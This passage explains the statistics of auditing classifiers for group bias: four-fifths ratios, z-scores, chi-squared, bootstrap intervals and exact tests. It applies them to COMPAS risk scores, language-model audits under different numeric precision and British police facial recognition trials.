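The ratio for *Jones* is 99% only because it compares pass rates. Black officers failed nearly five times as often as white officers. The four-fifths rule is therefore hard to apply to error rates. A classifier with error rates of 8% and 5% is correct 92% and 95% of the time, which gives a ratio of 97%, but the lower error rate is only 63% of the higher one. The gap in standard errors has the same size whether an auditor counts errors or correct decisions.

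Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, argues that courts should require practical significance. As the First Circuit conceded, even a tiny disparity becomes statistically significant with enough data. After *Jones*, employers may therefore have to investigate small deviations. The case for requiring a minimum disparity is strongest when two employers have the same selection rates but only the larger employer faces liability. Eissenstat proposes a "10% rule" as a uniform test of the disparity's size.

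The best argument against requiring a disparity to be large is that the law sets no minimum size and judges have no good way to invent one. According to Maatman and Riley (2014), the First Circuit tried to define a test of practical significance and concluded that it could not do so "in any principled and predictable manner". Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics* (2017), adds that courts use "practical significance" for two separate questions, how large a disparity is and how confident they can be that it exists. He thinks confidence matters throughout a case but size should count only when the employer defends the practice as necessary, so a small disparity could still require a justification.

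Tobia's distinction is the same as the one between a gap and its N-sigma score. Critics of *Jones* are right that 7.14 standard deviations do not make a 1-point gap large, but the four-fifths rule is a poor substitute because its result depends on which outcome a court counts. Courts could avoid both problems by stating the gap itself with a confidence interval, though judges would still have to decide how large a gap should be legal.

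Tobia cites a count in which three federal appeals courts oppose requiring practical significance, six endorse the requirement and three have no clear precedent. He cautions that the count may exaggerate the split. For instance, it includes *Waisome* among the rulings that endorse the requirement, but *Waisome* can also be read as a ruling about how far to trust the evidence.

### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

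The EEOC, which enforces the ban on employment discrimination, lacked a quorum for much of 2025 after President Trump removed two Democratic commissioners, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. In July 2026, its new majority proposed ending the annual reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workforce (EEOC, 2026). Those reports are one source of the counts used in standard-deviation calculations.

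The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but it had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The EEOC says it can make binding rules under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Rescinding the guidelines would therefore leave in place the statute, which has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991, and the court rulings on standard deviations.

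## COMPAS risk scores: the same gap by three methods

American courts also use classifiers. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, uses defendants' answers to a questionnaire to score their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, judges use the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The news organisation ProPublica tested the scores there in 2016, and Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explain the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

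They obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, so they treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters. A false positive is a defendant who scored 5 or more but had no such arrest.

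| Defendants | Score of 5 or more | Score of 1 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not arrested again | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, not arrested again | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |
| Black, arrested again | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| White, arrested again | 505 | 461 | 966 |

The false positive rates are 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, a gap of 21.4 percentage points. DSSG's *COMPAS Analysis using Aequitas*, a demonstration of a software tool for bias audits, has the same counts.

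The data have two known faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built the two-year data set, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This has little effect on false positive rates, because their denominators contain only people who did not reoffend. ProPublica also matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases had a wrong match. That is too few to explain the gap. Even if 3.75% of Black defendants had wrong matches, and every one made a correctly flagged reoffender look like a false positive, the corrected false positive rate would still be about 40%, and the gap about 17 points.

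### The score

The pooled false positive rate is 1,154 in 3,283, or 35.2%, which gives a standard error of 1.67 percentage points and a gap of 12.8 standard errors. The unpooled standard error is 1.61 percentage points, which gives a gap of 13.3 standard errors. The two results are close because both groups are large and similar in size.

ProPublica had the records of everyone the county scored in those two years, so the figures of 12.8 and 13.3 standard errors matter only for a wider population, such as defendants COMPAS would assess in later years under the same conditions. For that population, chance is not a plausible explanation of the gap.

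### Chi-squared: the pooled score, squared

A chi-squared test starts from the counts instead of the rates. If both groups had the pooled false positive rate of 35.2%, the expected counts would be about 631 false positives among the 1,795 Black defendants and about 523 among the 1,488 white defendants. For each cell of the table, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count.

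| Cell | Observed | Expected | Difference | Squared difference ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, false positive | 805 | 631.0 | +174.0 | 48.0 |
| Black, correct | 990 | 1,164.0 | −174.0 | 26.0 |
| White, false positive | 349 | 523.0 | −174.0 | 57.9 |
| White, correct | 1,139 | 965.0 | +174.0 | 31.4 |

The last column adds up to 163.3, which is the chi-squared statistic. It is also the square of the pooled score, 12.78, and this is true of every two-by-two table. The four differences always have the same size, because moving one person out of a cell while keeping the row and column totals fixed means adjusting the other three cells by one as well. With $g$ for the gap, that common size is

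$$d = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,|g| = \frac{|g|}{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

Chi-squared is $d^2$ times the sum of one over each expected count. That sum simplifies to $\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$ divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so

$$\chi^2 = \frac{g^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)} = \text{score}^2.$$

The thresholds also match, since a two-sided test at the 5% level uses 1.96 for the z-score and its square, 3.84, for chi-squared. An auditor who reports both results for the same two groups is therefore presenting the same evidence twice.

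Squaring the pooled score to get chi-squared removes its sign, which indicates which group has the higher error rate. The COMPAS false negative rate, the share of people who reoffend despite low scores among all who reoffend, is 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants, a gap of −19.7 points and a pooled score of −10.5. Chi-squared is 163 for the false positives and 110 for the false negatives. Those two values alone don't show that COMPAS overstates risk more often for Black defendants and understates it more often for white defendants.

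### Six groups in one test

Chi-squared has an advantage with more than two groups because the same sum works for a table of any size. DSSG gives counts for all six racial categories in the Broward County records. Across the six, 1,282 of the 3,963 people who did not reoffend (32.3%) were false positives, and the expected counts below use this rate. The scores are pooled comparisons with white defendants.

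| Group | False positives | Rate | Expected false positives | Gap to white defendants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 805 of 1,795 | 44.8% | 580.7 | +21.4 points | 12.8 |
| White | 349 of 1,488 | 23.5% | 481.4 | | |
| Hispanic | 87 of 405 | 21.5% | 131.0 | −2.0 points | −0.8 |
| Other | 36 of 244 | 14.8% | 78.9 | −8.7 points | −3.0 |
| Asian | 2 of 23 | 8.7% | 7.4 | −14.8 points | −1.7 |
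| Native American | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 2.6 | +14.0 points | 0.9 |

Adding up all twelve cells gives a chi-squared of 244. The threshold is higher than for two groups because six rates have more ways to differ by chance. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of groups minus one, or five here. If all the true rates are equal, chi-squared exceeds 11.1 only 5% of the time.

Testing all six groups at once avoids the false alarms that come from testing many pairs, but a high result doesn't show which groups differ, so the auditor has to go back to the individual rates. Without the Black defendants, chi-squared falls from 244 to 12.9, which is still above the threshold of 9.5 for four degrees of freedom. More than half of the 12.9 comes from the category "Other". The square root of 244, 15.6, is not a number of standard errors, because chi-squared equals the squared score only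 when there are two groups.

A test of several groups at once can also miss a gap that a direct comparison of two groups would find. A single gap of 2.5 standard errors contributes about 6.3 to chi-squared, which is above the two-group threshold of 3.84. If the rest of a six-group table adds about 4, as it typically would by chance, the total is 10.3, which is below the six-group threshold of 11.1.

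### When the counts are small

Chi-squared and the score both use a smooth curve to approximate counts, which can only be whole numbers. Yates's continuity correction allows for this by moving each observed count half a person closer to the expected one. Some statistical programs apply it by default to two-by-two tables, so their chi-squared is smaller than the squared score. The correction hardly matters for Black and white defendants, lowering chi-squared from 163.3 to 162.4. It matters more for Native American and white defendants, lowering the score from 0.93 to 0.52, because the observed and expected counts differ by only 1.1 people.

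The usual rule of thumb is that every expected count should be at least 5. In larger tables, many statisticians accept smaller counts if no more than a fifth of the cells are below 5 and none is below 1. The six-group table meets this looser rule, since only one of its twelve cells, the 2.6 expected false positives among Native American defendants, is below 5. The comparison of Native American with white defendants does not meet the usual rule, because it has an expected count of 1.9.

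A comparison can pass the rule and still give an unreliable result. The comparison of Asian with white defendants has an expected count of 5.3 in its smallest cell. Its pooled score is −1.7 and its unpooled score is −2.5, so the choice of formula determines whether the gap exceeds 2 standard errors. The unpooled score is further from zero because its formula uses the 8.7% rate observed among only 23 people, which makes the standard error too small. An exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible count, is safer here.

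### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula for the standard error with repeated random draws from the test data. For the gap between Black and white defendants, it works as follows:

1. List the 1,795 outcomes for Black defendants, with a 1 for each of the 805 false positives and a 0 for everyone else. Make the same kind of list for the 1,488 white defendants.
2. Draw 1,795 outcomes at random from the first list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some defendants will come up several times and others not at all. Draw 1,488 from the second list in the same way.
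3. Calculate the two false positive rates in these new samples and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 gaps.
5. Sort the gaps and read off the 250th and the 9,750th. The range between them is a 95% percentile interval.

The unpooled formula gives an interval from 18.2 to 24.5 points, and the bootstrap interval will match it to within about a tenth of a point. They agree because drawing 1,795 times from a list in which 44.8% of the entries are ones is the same random process that the formula describes. The resampled gaps therefore have a standard deviation of 1.61 points, equal to the unpooled standard error, and with hundreds of errors in each group, their distribution is very close to normal. The remaining difference comes from random variation in the resampling, which typically moves each end of the interval by about 0.04 points with 10,000 resamples.

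An auditor can also imitate the pooled version by drawing both samples from one merged list of 3,283 outcomes. The resampled gaps then centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.67 points. But the auditor cannot use 10,000 resamples to estimate how unlikely a score of 12.8 is, because none is likely to come near a gap of 21.4 points. Beyond about 4 standard errors, the auditor learns only that the probability is below 1 in 10,000.

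The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard errors are harder to derive. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were "nearly twice as likely" as white ones to be classed as higher risk. The ratio of the two rates is 1.91, and an auditor can find an interval for it by dividing instead of subtracting in step 3. A formula for the ratio's interval gives 1.72 to 2.12. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, prefer formulas for the fairness measures they study. They complain that researchers often report such measures with no statistical control, or resample the data and then assume a normal distribution that doesn't fit. The percentile method avoids that assumption because it takes the interval directly from the sorted results.

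### What the interval adds

An interval shows the size of the gap separately from the uncertainty. In *Jones*, the case about hair tests for drugs, the score was 7.14, more than half of the 12.8 for COMPAS, even though the COMPAS gap is about twenty times as large. The interval can't be recovered from the score alone, but a reader who has the interval of 18.2 to 24.5 points can recover the score by dividing the middle of the interval by half its width and multiplying by 1.96.

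The reader can also compare the interval with a value other than zero. If a court would tolerate a gap of up to 5 points, the COMPAS gap is too large, since the whole interval lies above 5. Intervals are most informative when the score is low. For Native American defendants, the score is 0.9, and the unpooled formula, although very rough for eight people, gives an interval from about −20 to 48 points. That range includes both no gap and a gap twice as large as the one for Black defendants, so the low score does not establish that COMPAS treats Native American defendants much like white defendants.

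### When the percentile bootstrap fails

The bootstrap resamples only outcomes that are in the data. If none of the 23 Asian defendants had been a false positive, every resample would have had a false positive rate of 0%, and the interval would have run from 0% to 0%. But if the true rate were 12%, a sample of 23 people would still contain no false positives about 5% of the time.

In an audit reported in *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model to predict from census records who was employed. At one cut-off, the model selected fewer than 1 in 1,000 people and nobody from at least one racial group. The ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest was therefore zero in every resample, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0. The data were too thin to estimate the ratio, even though the interval makes the estimate look precise.

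Ignoring the direction of the gap causes another failure. In the same study, a model that predicts hospital readmissions selected men and women at rates 0.2 points apart, a difference consistent with chance under a pooled test (p = 0.64). The percentile interval, 0.03 to 1.75 points, excluded zero only because Zhang and Chu subtracted the lower rate from the higher one in each resample, so no resampled gap could be negative. If they had subtracted the women's rate from the men's every time, the interval would have included zero, because the order reversed in some resamples.

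Resampling also has to follow the structure of the data. Some patients in the readmission records had several hospital stays, so Zhang and Chu resampled patients instead of stays.

### Northpointe's reply

According to ProPublica, Northpointe called the gap "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. The company did not argue that the gap was due to chance. Its standard was predictive parity, which requires a high score to be equally reliable for every group.

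Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 805 of 2,174 Black defendants (37.0%) and 349 of 854 white defendants (40.9%) were not arrested again. These are the same 805 and 349 people counted in the false positive rates, but divided by everyone with a high score instead of everyone who was not arrested again. This changes the gap from +21.4 percentage points to −3.8, and the pooled z-score from 12.8 to −1.96.

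The two denominators are easy to confuse. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe stated that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", but the correct figure for that group is 37%. The 45% is the false positive rate, the share of Black non-reoffenders who were scored as higher risk.

The second score is −1.957 to three decimals, so it just misses the usual threshold of 1.96, and the interval for the gap runs from −7.7 points to almost exactly zero. The data are consistent with predictive parity, but also with high scores being noticeably less reliable for white defendants. ProPublica's mistake in building the data set also affects this comparison more, because it changed the predictive values.

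Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no classifier could meet both standards here. The false positive rate (FPR) depends on the share of the group that reoffends, $p$, on the share of high scorers who reoffend, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), and on the false negative rate (FNR):

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR).$$

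If two groups have the same PPV but different values of $p$, they cannot match on both false positive rate and false negative rate. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had had the combined PPV of 61.9% and the combined false negative rate of 34.6% for both groups, the false positive rates would have been 42.6% for Black defendants and 26.1% for white defendants, and the pooled score would still have been 9.9.

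Some critics thought that ProPublica should have counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending. With that cut-off, ProPublica still found false positive rates of 16% and 5%, and Chouldechova also found that the imbalance persisted.

The gap of 12.8 standard errors therefore rules out chance but doesn't show whether COMPAS is unfair. The strongest argument for Northpointe's standard is that judges need a given risk score to mean the same thing for every defendant. The strongest argument for ProPublica's is that people who will not reoffend have a strong interest in not being classed as dangerous, and Black defendants in this group were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be classed that way. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's.

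Chouldechova showed that if a high score brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. For example, if a high score meant ten more days in jail, the difference would be 2.1 days. This is a strong reason to care about false positive rates where high scores lead to detention, but a weaker one where they lead to extra help. The calculation uses the gap in percentage points, not the number of standard errors.

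### The same audit under different arithmetic

An audit result can also change even if the people tested stay the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and this can move a case near the cut-off across it. Companies often choose coarser rounding because it is cheaper. In Zhang and Chu's tests of a language model with 4 billion parameters, a million decisions cost about 42 dollars with strict 32-bit arithmetic and 12 dollars with an 8-bit format.

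Zhang and Chu varied only the numerical settings, keeping the models, test records, cut-offs and audit code fixed. They used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Their audits had a pass mark of 5 percentage points for two gaps. The first was the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates. The second, the equalized-odds gap, was the same difference in true positive rates or false positive rates, whichever was larger. They described the 5-point mark as a diagnostic criterion, not a standard of fairness.

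Small changes in arithmetic had little effect. TF32, a slightly coarser number format, changed 41 of the 4-billion-parameter model's 204,204 decisions and no pass-fail verdicts. A verdict changed only in a later analysis that weighted the census records to represent California's population. In that analysis, a gap of 4.999 points became 5.01 on one graphics processor and 5.03 on another, which turned a pass into a fail. The gap's standard error was 0.62 points, so this change had no statistical meaning.

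The cheaper settings that companies use in deployment changed some verdicts. Rounding during the calculation may not be the only cause, because these settings can also round the model's stored parameters or use different software. Zhang and Chu compared the changed verdicts with 95% percentile bootstrap intervals for the original gaps.

| Models | Verdicts changed where the interval contained 5 points | Verdicts changed where it did not |
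|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and a small neural network | 5 of 14 | 0 of 26 |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | 1 of 3 | 0 of 17 |
| Language model, 24 billion parameters | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

All eight changes occurred where the interval contained the pass mark. Zhang and Chu thought of this comparison for the first two rows after seeing the results, but they fixed the rule for the last row in advance.

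The bootstrap interval estimates how much the gap would vary with other samples of people. It does not measure the effect of rounding, because the numerical settings change decisions about the same people. The interval is still related to that effect because an interval that contains 5 points usually belongs to a gap near 5 points, and even a modest disturbance can move such a gap to the other side of 5. For the 60 verdicts in the first two rows, distance from 5 points identified the changes as well as the interval did, since the 17 gaps nearest to 5 points also included all six that changed.

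The larger language model's employment predictions had a very high score but an uncertain verdict. With strict arithmetic, the model failed the audit because its selection rates for men and women differed by 5.7 points, with a bootstrap interval of 4.3 to 7.0 points. That gap is 8.1 standard errors from zero but only about 1 from the pass mark. An 8-bit format reduced the gap to 4.2 points, and the model passed.

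Zhang and Chu tested whether that reduction would recur with other people by using a paired bootstrap, which applies both settings to the same resampled records each time. The 8-bit format reduced the gap by 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. The reduction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the sample, but the verdict differed between the two settings in only about three quarters of the resamples. The 8-bit format also raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cut-off to select the original number, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again, so it had not become better at treating men and women alike.

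A large change in decisions can move a gap across the pass mark even when the gap's original interval excludes that mark. When Zhang and Chu gave the smaller language model a more realistic cut-off for employment, using the 8-bit format changed 13% of its decisions. Its equalized-odds gap fell from 7.4 points (interval 6.5 to 8.1) to 4.6, which turned a fail into a pass.

In small groups, even a tiny change in arithmetic can noticeably alter an N-sigma score. With the most precise arithmetic, the smaller language model flagged 11 of 43 hospital stays that ended in readmission for Hispanic patients, and 200 of 1,731 for white patients. With TF32, it flagged one fewer stay in each group, and the pooled score fell from 2.8 to 2.4. Both scores exceed 2, but the Bonferroni threshold for the six possible comparisons between racial groups is 2.6, so two changed decisions out of nearly 1,800 made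 a significant gap insignificant. The smallest expected count was 5.1, just above the rule-of-thumb minimum, and the gap would not have been significant under either setting in an exact test with the same correction.

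## British police tests of facial recognition: conclusions from very few errors

In British police tests of facial recognition, a conclusion about bias can depend on fewer than ten errors. Police use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in the street. Cameras film passers-by, and software scores how similar each face is to each photograph on a watchlist. If a score reaches the face-match threshold, the software alerts an officer. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, which are alerts for people who aren't on the watchlist, but the software then misses more of the people who are.

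The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, has tested software from NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight. It used mostly the same 400 or so participants each time, so the four tests are not independent evidence for a pattern that recurs across them.

### NEC, 2023

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. The 405 participants, mostly acting extras and police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later compared the video with 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any match was a mistake. The Met's real watchlists had fewer than 10,000 photographs, but Mansfield used a larger one to get enough errors to analyse.

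The table shows how many people had at least one false alert. None of the 24 participants of mixed or other ethnicity did.

| Threshold | Asian (98 people) | Black (111) | White (170) | Mansfield's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No variation |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not significant |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Not significant |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | Significant |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | Significant |

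The row for 0.60 comes from a run with looser face-detection settings. With the original settings, six people had false alerts, two of them Asian and four Black.

Mansfield counted a system as equitable if its performance did not vary between groups, if the variation was not statistically significant, or if the variation was too small to matter in practice. He concluded that false alerts were equitable at settings of 0.60 and above, and he recommended those settings.

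The Met continued to use the software, noting that there was no statistically significant bias at settings of 0.60 or higher. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy also accepted that the variation at those settings was "statistically insignificant". But participants at a workshop held by the Met and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2023 questioned the standard deviation and significance of the results, according to Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*.

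The best-known critic is Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex who had earlier reviewed the Met's trials independently. In August 2025 he objected that the Met's conclusions rested on "just seven false matches" from a system that had scanned millions of faces, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He is right that seven is very few, but the millions of faces are irrelevant because a test's precision depends on its own size. The study did assess 0.64, the setting the Met uses, although Fussey claimed it had not. It found no false alerts at that setting, so there were no errors to compare between groups.

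In an October 2025 report, the Met disclosed that eight of ten false alerts in its operational use of facial recognition had involved Black people. It called this a "very small sample size" and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. As in *Hazelwood*, whether the imbalance is significant depends on the benchmark. By an exact calculation, eight out of ten is significantly high at the 5% level unless Black people made up at least about 44% of the faces scanned. Even a significant imbalance could come from the watchlist as well as the software, because most false matches are between people of the same ethnicity and sex.

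### Cognitec and Idemia, October 2025

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to search a database for the person in a still image. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), covers the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. NPL ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 photographs, and recorded how often the software returned a false match.

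| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the Asian and Black false match rates were each about 3.6 standard errors above the White rate, based on NPL's standard errors. The rate for Black women was also 3.6 standard errors above the 0.4% rate for Black men. At 0.85, NPL judged the variation too small to assess for significance. A stricter threshold reduces everyone's risk of a false match, but most of the few errors left at 0.85 still affected Black women.

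*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reported that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024 and had ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month after giving it. The data protection regulator said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

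The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's software with Idemia's, which did far better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), Idemia's software made no false positives or false negatives at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale of scores. NPL then lowered the threshold to 2,010 to produce some errors. The false positive rates were 6.6% for Black people, 6.3% for Asian people and 3.5% for White people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

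A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is true at the thresholds that gave no errors, but not at every threshold. At a threshold of 2,010, false positive rates differed significantly by age. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the software recognised 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people, also a significant difference. Nobody would choose either threshold for photographs as good as NPL's. But NPL warns that poorer images can shift the scores, so a threshold that gave no errors in the test may give some on security camera footage.

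### Corsight, March 2026

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) replayed the street video from 2022 through Corsight's software. The test had 401 participants, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people, and a watchlist of 180,000.

| Threshold | People with false alerts | False alerts | Asian rate | Black rate | White rate | Verdict |
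|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | No variation |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.00% | Not significant |
| 55 | 3 | 7 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.00% | Not significant |
| 50 | 10 | 21 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0.00% | Significant |
| 45 | 27 | 48 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% | Significant |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. The three people with false alerts at that setting were an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman, and the woman accounted for five of the seven alerts.

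NPL calculated the share of each participant's walks that set off a false alert, then averaged these shares within each group. This makes the person the unit of analysis, so ten walks by one person don't count as ten people. NPL used Welch's t-test to compare two groups and analysis of variance (ANOVA) for three or more. ANOVA compares the spread between group averages with the spread within groups. NPL did not correct for running many tests.

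### Welch's test and the unpooled score

Welch's test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}},$$

where $\bar x$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of people. Suppose that each value is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The average is then the error rate $p$, and the squared distances from it add up to $np(1-p)$. The usual formula for $s^2$ divides that sum by $n-1$, which gives

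$$\frac{s^2}{n} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}.$$

This is the unpooled formula with $n-1$ in place of $n$. For 80 errors in 1,000 cases and 200 in 4,000, both formulas give a gap of 3.2 standard errors.

Welch's test also replaces the normal curve with a t-distribution, which has fatter tails when samples are small. This changed a conclusion in the 2023 test, where the NEC software recognised 83% of the Black women on the watchlist and 90% of everyone else on it. The gap was 1.98 standard errors. The normal curve gives a probability of 0.048 for a gap that large, just under the 5% limit, but Mansfield got 0.051 from Welch's test and so reported no significant difference. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points. The result described as "equitable" is therefore consistent with anything from no gap to one that would leave many more wanted Black women unrecognised.

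### Why Welch's test fails with a handful of errors

If one person in a group of $n$ has a false alert rate of $x$ and everyone else has a rate of zero, the group average is $x/n$. The squared distances from the average add up to $x^2(1-1/n)$. Dividing by $n-1$ gives the sample variance, $s^2 = x^2/n$, so the standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, is also $x/n$. So the group's average is exactly one standard error above that of a group with no errors, whatever $x$ and $n$ are.

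At threshold 55, only one Black woman set off false alerts, and no White women did. Black women had an average false alert rate of 0.83% with a standard error of 0.83%, so Welch's statistic is 1. It would also have been 1 if she had set off an alert on just one of her ten walks, or on all ten.

If $k$ people in one group have false alerts at the same rate and nobody in the other group has any, the statistic is about $\sqrt{k}$. It is smaller if the $k$ people's rates differ. The difference between the groups can therefore be significant only if at least four people in the first group have false alerts.

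Wilding and Boffey wrote that at some settings Cognitec's software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. At the 0.80 setting, the White participants' average rate was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%. A standard error equal to the average indicates that only one person had any false positives. There is strong evidence that the rate was much higher for Black women, but the "100" depends on one White woman, and the ratio would have been infinite without her false positives.

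ANOVA has a different weakness when errors are rare. Its standard form assumes that every group has the same spread, and groups with no errors lower the estimate of that spread. At threshold 50, Corsight's software had an average false alert rate of 2.67% for Black women, with a standard error of 1.73 percentage points. That is only 1.5 standard errors above the rate of zero for White women, so the difference would not have been significant under Welch's test. The variation across the six combinations of ethnicity and sex was still significant under ANOVA.

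### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test holds the total number of people with errors fixed and calculates the probability that they would be divided at least this unevenly between the groups if group made no difference. It doesn't use a standard error.

Suppose that four people in the Corsight test had false alerts and all four were Black. If ethnicity made no difference, any four of the 279 Black and White participants would be equally likely to be the ones affected. The probability that all four would be Black is

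$$\frac{111}{279}\times\frac{110}{278}\times\frac{109}{277}\times\frac{108}{276} = 0.024.$$

A two-sided test adds the probability of every other outcome that is at least as unlikely. There are none here, because even the opposite extreme, four White people, has a probability of 13%.

| Black people with false alerts (of 111), with none among 168 White people | Unpooled score | Pooled score | Fisher's exact probability |
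|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.009 |

The exact test needs at least four people with false alerts to reach significance, but the pooled score passes 1.96 with only three, because the normal curve can mislead when there are so few errors. At threshold 55, two Black participants and no White ones had false alerts, which gives an exact probability of 0.16. That result would be unsurprising whether or not the software's false alert rate was the same for both groups.

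Suppose the software would give a false alert for 2% of Black people over ten walks, and for no White people. A test of this size would find a significant difference only 18% of the time. The false alert rate for Black people would have to be about 5% for the test to have 80% power.

### What a count of zero leaves open

If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This probability falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so if the true rate is above $3/n$, the chance of seeing no errors is less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

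At Corsight's threshold of 63, there were no errors among the 111 Black, 98 Asian and 168 White participants. True rates of up to about 2.7% for Black people, 3.1% for Asian people and 1.8% for White people remain plausible. These rates are the shares of people who would set off at least one false alert in about ten walks past the camera, with a watchlist of 180,000. The results are compatible with equal rates, but also with a rate of 2% for Black people and zero for White people.

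The ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors to either side is unreliable for small counts, and with no errors it has no width, like the bootstrap interval. The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed rate $\hat p$. It contains every $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table applies both kinds of interval to the seven people with false alerts in the NEC test.

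| Group | People with false alerts | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4 of 98 (4.1%) | 0.2% to 8.0% | 1.6% to 10.0% |
| Black | 3 of 111 (2.7%) | −0.3% to 5.7% | 0.9% to 7.6% |
| White | 0 of 170 (0%) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.2% |

The Wilson limit for White people is a little above the 1.8% from the rule of three because a 95% interval allows for error on both sides.

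### The seven people in the NEC test

With three groups, Fisher's method adds up the probabilities of all divisions of seven people that are no more likely than the observed one. For four Asian, three Black and no White people, the result is 0.017. The imbalance that Mansfield called not significant is therefore significant at his 5% level when an exact test uses his ethnic groups. With the original detection settings and six people, the probability is 0.027.

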